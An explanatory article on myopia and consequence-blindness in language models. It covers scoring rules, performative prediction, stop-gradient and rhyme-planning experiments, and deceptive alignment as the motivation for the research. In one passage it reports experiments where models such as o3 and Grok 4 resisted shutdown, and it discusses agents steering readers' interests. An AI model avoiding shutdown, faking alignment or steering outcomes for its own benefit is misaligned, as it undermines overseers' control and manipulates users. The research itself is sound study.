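# Myopia in predictive models: choosing outputs without regard to their effects

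## Prediction, training objectives and kinds of goal

A predictive model takes in some information and gives probabilities for what it has not seen, such as the next word of a text or tomorrow's weather. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, *myopia* is a loose name for several ways such a model might disregard the future. The most important for predictors is consequence-blindness, which means choosing an output independently of any effect of producing it. A consequence-blind model may know a great deal about effects, including those of its own predictions, but it does not choose its predictions for their effects.

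Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Daniel, each publish an estimate of a company's profits for the quarter just ended. Both have large followings and know that a high estimate will raise the company's share price within the hour. Ruth publishes the figure she believes, though she could also accurately predict its effect on the share price. Daniel owns shares in the company, so he publishes the figure that will raise their price most. He may know the same things as Ruth about the company and the market.

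*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, between honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause, and making predictions in order to influence outcomes. It calls a predictor like Ruth "disinterested", meaning that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Such a predictor can still forecast other people's plans and deceptions, and the results of releasing its own answers, because these are facts about the world. The questions are whether a trained model can be disinterested, under what conditions training makes it so, and how much safety would follow.

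### How a sequence model learns

Most of the debate concerns language models. These are sequence models, which take the beginning of a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give probabilities for the next one. To train such a model, developers split a large body of existing text into tokens. At every position, the model uses the preceding tokens to give a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token.

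The usual measure of error is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the text "The bank raised interest" continues with "rates", a model that gave "rates" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position. A probability of 0.8 would have given a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 would have given 4.61.

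A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which in a large model number in the billions or more. Gradient descent adjusts them by calculating how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this over many batches of text. The model's last layer gives each candidate token a raw score, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a candidate's raw score equals the candidate's probability, minus 1 if the candidate is the correct token. If the correct token, "rates", has probability 0.5 and "in" has 0.3, the slopes are −0.5 and +0.3, so the step raises the score of "rates" and lowers the score of "in". This calculation uses the model's probabilities and the token in the text, and has no term for what a reader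 might do on seeing the prediction.

The theory of scoring rules, first developed for human forecasters, explains why a penalty of this kind leads to honest probabilities rather than exaggerated ones. A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probabilities she reported and what then happened. Let S(p, q) be her expected score if she reports the probabilities p and the outcome follows the probabilities q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, is strictly proper.

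Suppose "rates" follows those four words 70 per cent of the time and "in" follows them the other 30. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611. An overconfident model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.765, and one that gives 0.5 to each averages 0.693. Some natural-looking scoring rules do not favour the honest forecast. If a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, then someone who believes 70 per cent should report 100, because she would average 0.7 instead of the 0.58 she would get by reporting her true belief. The quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, doubles the probability given to the outcome and subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities. Under this rule, she would average 0.58 by reporting her true belief and 0.4 by reporting certainty.

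All of this assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. That is a safe assumption for text that someone has already written, but Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an AI system that publishes predictions of share prices, where it fails because traders will buy or sell in response. They prove that for any strictly proper rule there are situations of this sort in which the best-scoring report is one the forecaster does not believe. So even if Daniel owned no shares, being paid for accuracy could be enough to tempt him if one forecast would make the outcome easier to predict than another would.

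A trained model produces text by *rollout*, in which software samples a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the model and repeats. Starting from "The bank raised interest", the software might draw "in", and the model must then continue "The bank raised interest in", so its output has changed what it must predict next. In ordinary pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model's outputs are not fed back into it. The context at each position comes from existing text, whatever probabilities the model gave earlier, so giving "in" a high probability does not make the rest of the sentence easier to predict. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) bases its case for consequence-blindness on the fact that the training data already exist and the model's decisions do not affect them.

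Chat assistants, however, are trained further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers sample whole answers from the model and reward those that evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators. Claims about a pretrained model may therefore not hold for the chat assistant built from it.

### Means and ends

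An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it expects the goal to bring about something else. A terminal goal, which philosophers often call a "final" goal, is one that it pursues for its own sake. Daniel wants the share price to rise only because he wants money, so the rise is an instrumental goal. Somebody else might publish the same inflated estimate because they enjoy watching prices jump, and for them the rise would be a terminal goal. An observer who saw only the estimates could not tell which kind of goal each person had.

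Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on instrumental goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some of these goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, it will often be able to make that goal more likely to come about if it still exists later. It therefore has a reason to go on existing, and so to avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from altering its final goals, since a later version of itself with different goals would no longer work for the present ones. Acquiring resources and information is also a convergent goal because they help with almost all projects.

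Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of these goals under the heading of power and tries to make precise the claim that power is a convergent goal. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and represents ignorance about those goals by drawing the function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then asks what such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue. He finds some truth in the claim, but proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many choices neither option gives more power in the relevant sense, so the agent's behaviour depends on its final goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

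Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical of the argument that agents will try to survive because survival helps them achieve their goals. An agent may have many final goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with staying switched on. The agent may therefore not try to survive on balance, even if survival would help with one of its goals. To support a worry about existential catastrophe, the argument must also cover situations in which the agent's own acts would lead to catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals it might have. Thorstad thinks the standard argument needs strong further premises about what agents value and how much, and that nobody has yet supplied them.

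Experiments do not settle the matter either. Thorstad discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. If a model continues with its assigned problems because nobody has clearly told it to stop, its behaviour is poor evidence of a drive to survive. These models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results provide little evidence about a model that has only learned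 to predict text.

The most important part of Bostrom's argument here is its first premise, that the agent has a goal extending into the future and chooses what it does now partly for what will happen later. A system that never chooses in that way has no reason to seek survival or resources as means to an end, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

### The objective and the model

A language model's training objective is the quantity that training improves, here the log loss. This is distinct from what the trained model itself aims at, if it aims at anything. Training selects for low prediction error, but the model does not necessarily "want" to predict the next token as a result. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), an early essay on the subject, makes this distinction by using "reward" for what the training environment gives an agent and "utility" for what the agent internally tries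 to maximise.

A model's training objective can differ from any goal the model has, because gradient descent adjusts parameters according to the model's predictions, and different internal processes can produce the same predictions. One model might turn contexts into probabilities without pursuing any goal. Another might represent low loss as a goal and predict well to achieve it. A third might have an unrelated goal and predict well because it expects good predictions to serve that goal. If all three give the same probabilities on the training text, they have the same loss.

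Suppose an employer tests Ruth and Daniel on company results from ten years ago, with the names removed. Their estimates cannot affect those share prices, so Daniel has no reason to shade his, and he may score as well as Ruth. The difference between them appears only when he publishes. Similarly, a model with a low loss on fixed data might still steer outcomes if it had the chance. This does not mean that training is likely to produce such a model. There may be good reasons to expect the simpler kind, but they would have to come from more than the loss alone.

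Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have, so a model's skill at prediction does not show what its goals are. A predictor also need not have final goals in any interesting sense. Tarsney describes language models on their own as not particularly agentic, but notes that developers can build them into larger systems that make and carry out plans.

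### Why researchers wanted myopia

Interest in myopia came largely from a worry about deception. A system with its own aims might behave well during training so that its developers would release it without changing those aims, and then pursue them after release. This is usually called deceptive alignment. Such a system gives up something now for a later benefit, so an agent that never does this would seem to have no reason to deceive its trainers.

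*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the idea with a button. Pressing it earns an agent 1 point in the current episode, or run of its task, and loses it 10 points in the next. An agent that counts both episodes doesn't press, because it would lose 9 points overall, while an agent that counts only the current episode presses to gain the point. Not pressing stands in for deception, because it gives up reward now for reward later, so the researchers were looking for agents that would reliably press.

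The same essay is mostly about how the hope might fail. An agent with no interest in later episodes will still leave the button alone if its goal is never to press it. Training that scores each episode separately also may not produce an agent that reasons one episode at a time. Writers have used "myopic" for a model that does not think about the future, for one that places no value on it, and for one that ignores its own effects on it, which has caused some confusion.

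## Three different properties called myopia

The 2023 essay that based its argument for consequence-blindness on fixed training data also distinguishes three properties called "myopia". *Cognitive myopia* means not representing or reasoning about the future. *Value myopia* means caring only about the present step, which for a predictor means the accuracy of its next prediction. The third is consequence-blindness, which according to the essay is the only one that next-token pretraining encourages.

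| Property | What it forbids | What it permits | Does next-token pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Any representation of what comes later | Reflexes and habits, including habits that later rewards shaped | No, because anticipating later text helps to predict the next token |
| Value myopia | Giving up accuracy now for accuracy later | Thinking about the future to get the present step right, and influencing events within that step | No, because training also fits early computations to the needs of later tokens |
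| Consequence-blindness | Choosing an output for its effects | Foresight, and internal preparation for later predictions | Yes, as long as the training text is fixed |

The last column describes what training encourages, but a particular trained model may differ. Cognitive myopia would probably reduce capability the most, since so many tasks require some anticipation of events.

### Having one property without another

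A property similar to value myopia appears in reinforcement learning, where designers often multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if its time discount rate is zero, meaning that γ is 0 and no reward after the present one counts. (In economics, a discount rate of zero gives the future full weight.) In the essay's button example, pressing gains 1 point now but loses 10 in the next episode, so it is worth 1 − 10γ. An agent that maximises discounted reward will press whenever γ is below 0.1. Seeing it press would therefore show only that it gives the future less than a tenth of the weight of the present, not that it gives the future no weight.

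The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. It doesn't limit what the agent knows or how it pursues the present reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions an agent that wants only its overseer's immediate approval, and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. This agent is value-myopic but not consequence-blind. The same could be true of Daniel, the forecaster who owns shares in the company. If he plans to sell within the hour and doesn't care what happens afterwards, he still has a reason to inflate his estimate, because the price will rise in time for him to profit.

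A forecaster can also be consequence-blind without being value-myopic. Suppose Ruth, the honest forecaster, must publish estimates for twelve companies in a week and wants all twelve to be accurate. The first company is easy, so she gives it ten minutes and spends the rest of Monday on the accounts of the fifth, which is hard. This makes her first estimate a little less accurate and her fifth more accurate, so she is not value-myopic. For every company, though, she publishes the figure she believes, whatever it will do to the share price. She considers later results when choosing how to spend her time, so only her choice of figures is consequence-blind. In a language model, gradient descent mostly determines how effort is divided, and the model need not decide anything.

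Cognitive myopia does not guarantee the other two properties. A system that does not represent the future cannot weigh it when making a choice, but training can still select the system's outputs for their future effects. Suppose a controller for the button consists of a single stored instruction, either "press" or "don't press", and a training program keeps whichever instruction gets more reward over two episodes. The program will keep "don't press" because of what pressing would do in the next episode, even though nothing in the controller represents that episode. To show that a system's outputs are independent of their effects, one must therefore know what its training rewarded, not only that it lacks foresight.

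### Why predicting the next token takes foresight

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a small example. If someone asks Claude what you call a person who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model must already have worked out that the next word will begin with a vowel.

The log loss rewards this. Suppose that, in the training text, nine in ten answers to this question are "An astronomer" and the rest are "A stargazer". A model that anticipates the noun gives "An" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss on the first word is 0.325. A model whose prediction is based only on "A" being more common in general gives "A" 0.8 and "An" 0.2, and its average loss is 1.47. The first model predicts the present token better because it has information about the next one, so even a predictor that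 optimized only its loss on the present token would benefit from looking ahead.

Predicting the next token in the record of a chess game can require looking several moves ahead. A strong player may have chosen a move because of a threat several moves away, and a model that can work out the threat will give that move a higher probability. But training rewards the model for predicting what the player did, not for winning, so if the player is a beginner who is about to lose a queen, the best prediction is the blunder.

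The phrase "next-token prediction" also makes the objective sound more short-sighted than it is. A model's probability for a continuation is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so its log loss on the continuation is the sum of its losses on those tokens. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) concludes that it is just as accurate to describe transformer training as learning to predict long stretches of text from the stretches before them. Those stretches already exist when training begins, so the model has no more influence over them under this description.

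### How early computations come to serve later tokens

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes a series of internal vectors, called *hidden states*, at each position in a text. Through attention, the computations at later positions can use the hidden states from earlier ones. The hidden states at the fifth token therefore help predict the sixth token and are also available to every later prediction in the same text.

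Training adjusts them for both uses. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ stand for the model's parameters as they operate at position i. The parameters are the same everywhere, and the subscript only keeps track of where they are doing their work. If L is the sum of the losses over all positions, its slope with respect to the parameters is

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction there, while those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. Researchers call the latter *off-diagonal* terms because they lie off the diagonal in a square grid of all the terms. Because of these terms, the 2023 essay denies that pretraining is value-myopic. A model may use some of its capacity at an easy token to prepare for a hard one, making the easy prediction somewhat worse.

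One reader of the essay objected that people who worry about a predictor valuing its future accuracy usually imagine it producing an unlikely token because the text after that token would be easier to predict. This would also trade present accuracy for later accuracy, but through the model's output, which pretraining does not feed back into the model. The off-diagonal terms work through hidden states instead.

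Another reader gave a toy example that separates the two routes. Each training example is a triple (x, y₁, y₂). One component of the model, f, turns x into an internal code z. A second, g₁, predicts y₁ from z, and a third, g₂, predicts y₂ from z and the true y₁. Training adjusts f and g₁ to lower the loss on y₁, and f and g₂ to lower the loss on y₂, so z has to be useful for both predictions.

Suppose x consists of two independent binary digits, a and b, where a is 1 nine times in ten and b is 1 half the time. Let y₁ equal a and y₂ equal b, and suppose z has room for only one digit. If f puts a in z, the loss on y₁ is 0, but g₂ has to predict b at even odds, and its average loss is 0.693. If f puts b in z, the loss on y₂ is 0, and g₁ has to predict a from its general frequency, for an average loss of 0.325. Training therefore favors the second arrangement, which has the lower total loss,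 even though a is the only digit that matters for y₁. The model predicts y₁ worse than it could in order to predict y₂ better. If z could hold two digits, f would put both in z and both losses would be 0.

Training selects the code partly for its usefulness to the second prediction, but never selects the first output for that purpose. Once f has passed on b, g₁'s best output is a probability of 0.9 that y₁ is 1. An output of 0.99 would raise g₁'s loss and do nothing for y₂, because g₂ receives the true y₁, not g₁'s output. If developers fed g₁'s output into g₂ in place of the true y₁ and let the gradient run back through it, training would put pressure on f to make that output carry information useful for y₂.

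### Experiments that block the later losses

To find out how much of this preparation goes on in real models, researchers have removed the off-diagonal terms and measured the damage. They use a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that makes training treat a quantity as constant. With stop-gradients in its attention layers, a transformer can still read its earlier hidden states, but the losses at later positions can no longer change the computations that produced them. (A stop-gradient on a published forecast does a different job.)

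Researchers at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, made an informal comparison of this kind by training four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients on the same data. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Stop-gradients did very little harm at 117 million parameters and more as the models grew. The team released no figures and called the work preliminary, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the trend.

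*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why hidden states might contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction in order to help with later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the features most useful for the current prediction happen to be useful for later ones too. Training with stop-gradients removes the incentive to pre-cache but leaves the breadcrumbs.

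The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. At each position the model receives a random number x. Most of the time it only has to return that number, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small model has trouble calculating ten sines at once, but it can easily calculate one at each position and add them up when necessary. When p is 0.01, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary two-layer model still learned to calculate them. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model with stop-gradients and 1.26 for always answering zero. When p was 0.3, the loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the one with stop-gradients.

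The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the version with stop-gradients 3.40. A third version, which could not read earlier positions at all, reached 5.33, so the model with stop-gradients kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of having a context. To measure how much accuracy on the present token the ordinary model gave up, the researchers trained a fourth model to focus on that token, using earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

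They then continued training models from Pythia, an open model family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between ordinary and stop-gradient training widened with size. This agrees with the trend at Conjecture, but the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so some of the widening might come from larger models having more to unlearn when stop-gradients are added.

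In a follow-up two years later, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a far larger gap in tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 without stop-gradients and 3.29 with them, a difference of 0.76, which is more than six times the one in GPT-2. The two studies used different data and blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues let the loss at a later position train the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into a form attention can use. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after that step, so those weights received no signal from later positions. The stricter block may account for part of the larger gap, and it makes it hard to defend a single figure for how much myopia raises the loss.

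Rofin and colleagues found another way that apparently useless information can get into a hidden state. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position and training develops it there, the model may compute it at other positions too. They call this *circuit sharing*. They studied it in a model they trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The model still represented these squares, though less reliably than the others, and both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to this. Finding information about the future in a hidden state therefore doesn't prove that training put it there to help with later predictions.

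They examined a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, by removing one internal feature at a time and comparing the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. If pre-caching explained the model's ability to look ahead, the features with the largest delayed effects should also have been the best for predicting tokens up to five places ahead. Instead, they found a negative correlation. Look-ahead in this model seems to come more from breadcrumbs than from pre-caching.

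There is better evidence that the two jobs compete. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that takes two steps for every token, one to store information for later and one to predict. They trained it at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, mostly on 20 billion tokens each. The two-step model had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size, by 0.042 at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. Because the extra step also gives the model more computation, the researchers trained a control that had the extra step but kept both jobs together. The two-step model's loss was about 0.02 lower than the control's at every size. Separating the jobs therefore helps by about the same amount at each size, and the extra computation accounts for the growth in the total gain. Most of these comparisons rest on a single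 training run, but the team repeated them with three random seeds at one size and found the same ordering.

All these experiments concern how a model uses its internal capacity. In each, the target was text or data that already existed, so the model could prepare for it but not change it.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of foresight in a language model comes from a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it" and whose second ends "rabbit". It is one of the examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that they found the model considering words that rhyme with "grab it" as early as the break between the lines, before it had written any of the second. Anthropic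 says its researchers had expected Claude to write word by word, without much forethought.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could produce such a line. It might improvise, choosing each word as it comes and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it might plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it. Planning, as the paper defines it, requires an internal representation of the later word that is active early and affects the words in between. The second condition is needed because a representation can be present without affecting the output. By this account, the work on Haiku showed the model planning for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

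Later results on open models are more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) splits planning into a forward stage, in which the model forms a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, and a backward stage, in which that representation affects the words leading up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked more closely at where information about the coming rhyme is and whether the model uses it there. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, that state contained a good deal of information about the rhyme. On general text, however, classifiers predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui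 then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme and let the model finish the couplet. If the model relied on that state, the second line should have switched to the other rhyme.

Changing the state at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B, whose second line switched rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78, because there were only five pairs of poems. In the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this change had almost no effect, but changing the state at the last word of the first line did have one. Those models seem to use information from the rhyming word when they produce the rhyme. The apparent conflict with *What's the plan?* may be partly a matter of definition, since the rhyming word is also at the end of the first line. Even so, a classifier's ability to predict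 a future word from a model's state is not evidence that the model uses that information.

How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output shared with the internal states behind its later outputs. For strings that follow the rules of an artificial grammar, the shared information decreased steadily for outputs further ahead. In a long path-finding task, the early computation contained a comparatively large amount of information about later steps, even in a model trained only to predict the next token.

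A consequence-blind predictor can plan a rhyme, although choosing earlier words so that "rabbit" will fit at the end can look like steering. People who write couplets choose their words that way, and a model that predicts couplets well must reproduce the pattern. Suppose that, after a certain first line, 60 per cent of human couplets end in "rabbit" and 40 per cent in "habit", and that the next word is "starving" in half of the rabbit couplets and in none of the others. The predictor can work out what each ending implies for the next word and give "starving" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3. It uses a representation of the ending to make this prediction, but the probability is still only the frequency with which "starving" follows that first line in human couplets.

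A steering model would depart from that figure. It might give "starving" a probability of 0.6 because that word leaves "rabbit" as the only ending and makes the rest of the line easier to predict. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies in real couplets and show that the model gave extra probability to words that made the rest of the line more predictable. None of the rhyme experiments makes that comparison. They show that some models represent a later word and that in a few cases the representation affects what the models write, but either kind of predictor could be expected to do this. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a finished assistant, so researchers who found steering in it would still have to determine whether it came from pretraining or from Anthropic's later training.

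## Why training on fixed data does not reward steering, and when that changes

Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for steering, because the model's outputs cannot change the text it has to predict. The argument has three premises: the text already exists, the training program scores each prediction only against the next token in it, and gradient descent changes the parameters only according to these scores. An output could have other effects during training, for example on an engineer who reads it in a log, but these don't change the score. If the premises hold, pretraining never makes an output more likely because of something the output caused. Whether the trained model chooses outputs without regard to their effects is a separate question.

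A 2022 version of the argument uses the distinction in ethics between judging an act by what kind of act it is (deontology) and judging it by its results (consequentialism). Training for predictive accuracy is deontological in this sense, because it scores each output by how well it matches the text, regardless of what might follow from it. Training can favor an instrumental goal, such as gaining resources, only if it leaves several courses of action open and selects among them by their results. Pretraining makes no such selection, because it does not involve sampling the model's outputs and observing their effects.

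Generative adversarial networks show what can happen when a model is not trained to predict fixed data. One network generates pictures, another tries to tell them from real ones, and training rewards the generator for pictures that pass as real. Hands are hard to draw, and one generator reportedly always posed anime characters with their hands out of sight. It could avoid hands because training scored only the pictures it composed. A predictor trained on existing pictures would have to predict hands wherever an artist had drawn them.

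Training data may not be fixed even if all the text was written before training began. Suppose developers used a curriculum in which a model's performance determined which documents it saw next. If poor performance led to easier documents, a model could lower its later losses by doing badly at first. Training would reward this only if it credited the early outputs with the lower losses that followed.

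### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Let ℓ(x; θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a piece of data x, and let p(x) be the probability of drawing x. The expected loss is

L(θ) = Σₓ p(x) ℓ(x; θ)

With fixed data, p does not depend on θ, so the slope of the expected loss is

∇L(θ) = Σₓ p(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ) = E[∇ℓ]

Here ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters and E for the average over the data. Training estimates this quantity by averaging the slopes over a batch.

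Now suppose the model's outputs affect the data, so that the probability of x becomes p_θ(x). Both factors in each product now depend on θ, and the product rule gives

∇L(θ) = Σₓ p_θ(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ) + Σₓ ℓ(x; θ) ∇p_θ(x)

Because ∇p_θ equals p_θ ∇log p_θ, this is the same as

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ ∇log p_θ(x)]

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derived the two parts in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, and *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) writes them in this form. The first part, E[∇ℓ], can be called the fitting term, since it fits the model to the data as they are, and the second, E[ℓ ∇log p_θ(x)], the steering term. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a program that included the steering term would make high-loss data less likely and low-loss data more likely.

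For example, a news site might predict which articles its readers will click, with an average loss of 0.2 on partisan readers, who are predictable, and 0.7 on moderate ones. The site puts a partisan article at the top of the page a fraction θ of the time. Moderate readers dislike this and leave, so the partisan share of the readership is 0.5 + 0.4θ. If θ has no effect on how accurately the site predicts either kind of reader, the fitting term is zero, and ordinary training does not push θ up or down. The steering term is 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.7), or −0.2, so training that followed it would raise θ. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the average loss falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although the site has not become any better at predicting either kind of reader.

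*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model's expected loss on the data it brings about its *performative risk*. A single forecast that alters its own outcome is a special case. Developers who know their model affects its data often release it, collect new data, retrain it on them and release it again. Each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it uses the fitting term and omits the steering term.

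Izzo and colleagues give a small example in which this makes a difference. The loss on a number z is θz, and releasing a model with parameter θ makes the average of z equal to a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the expected loss is 2θ² + θ. The fitting term is the average of z, 2θ + 1, so repeated small adjustments settle at θ = −0.5, where the expected loss is 0. The steering term adds 2θ. The full slope is then 4θ + 1, and following it leads to θ = −0.25, where the expected loss is −0.125. The improvement comes from taking into account how θ moves z. (If the developers refit the model completely to each new batch, with θ limited to between −1 and 1, it jumps back and forth between those two values and never settles.)

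Including the steering term takes deliberate effort, because calculating ∇log p_θ requires knowing how the world responds to the model. Izzo and colleagues assume a general form for the data distribution and estimate how it responds to the model from how the data changed over earlier releases of the model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) proposes changing the parameters slightly in opposite directions and estimating the data distribution that results from each change. Standard training does neither, so its updates don't reward changing the data, even if the data do change.

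### Selecting among whole models

Steering can still bring a reward if something outside gradient descent compares whole models by their results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's own behavior causes in the data it receives. They call an incentive to cause such shifts "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they looked for changes to the training method that would reveal it.

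Their main method was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. This can reward steering even if no one calculates the steering term. Suppose one copy of the news site has θ = 0.2 and another has θ = 0.8. Both predict each kind of reader equally well, but their average losses are 0.41 and 0.29, so selection would keep the second copy, which drove away more of the moderate readers.

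One of the tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the present round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning algorithm had a discount factor of 0, so it counted only the present reward and should have learned to defect. Defection is the desired behavior in this test because it means the incentive to invest in the next round has stayed hidden.

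Without population-based training, the agents almost always learned to defect, but they often learned to cooperate when it was added, particularly with a large population and frequent selection.

A second test used supervised learning. A predictor had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best guess for both was 0. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other would not vary at the next step. When the other number's variance is 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, and population-based training with large populations often failed it.

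Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than the learning algorithm does. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward. Agents learned to cooperate when it counted several rounds, but not when it counted only one. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every round. The researchers think this is because present and past cooperation are correlated. An agent that is cooperating now has probably been cooperating for some time, so it is likely to be earning 0 while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Selection based on the present reward alone can therefore favor the cooperator.

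Such a correlation can mislead a learner even without any selection among models. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, again with a discount factor of 0. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory and opening state. Otherwise, it always defected. The result shows only that such behavior is possible, but that means a discount factor of 0 is not always enough to make an agent act myopically.

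To remove the incentive, the researchers proposed *context swapping*, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, switching at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it, and gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced failures on both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

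Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their type's interest in its topic, and their interest in what they saw affected whether their type came back. With population-based training, the service's predictions became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60 per cent, the service changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more than an ordinarily trained service with the same accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers suspect that the copies of the service had become so different that a good recommender for one was no longer good for another.

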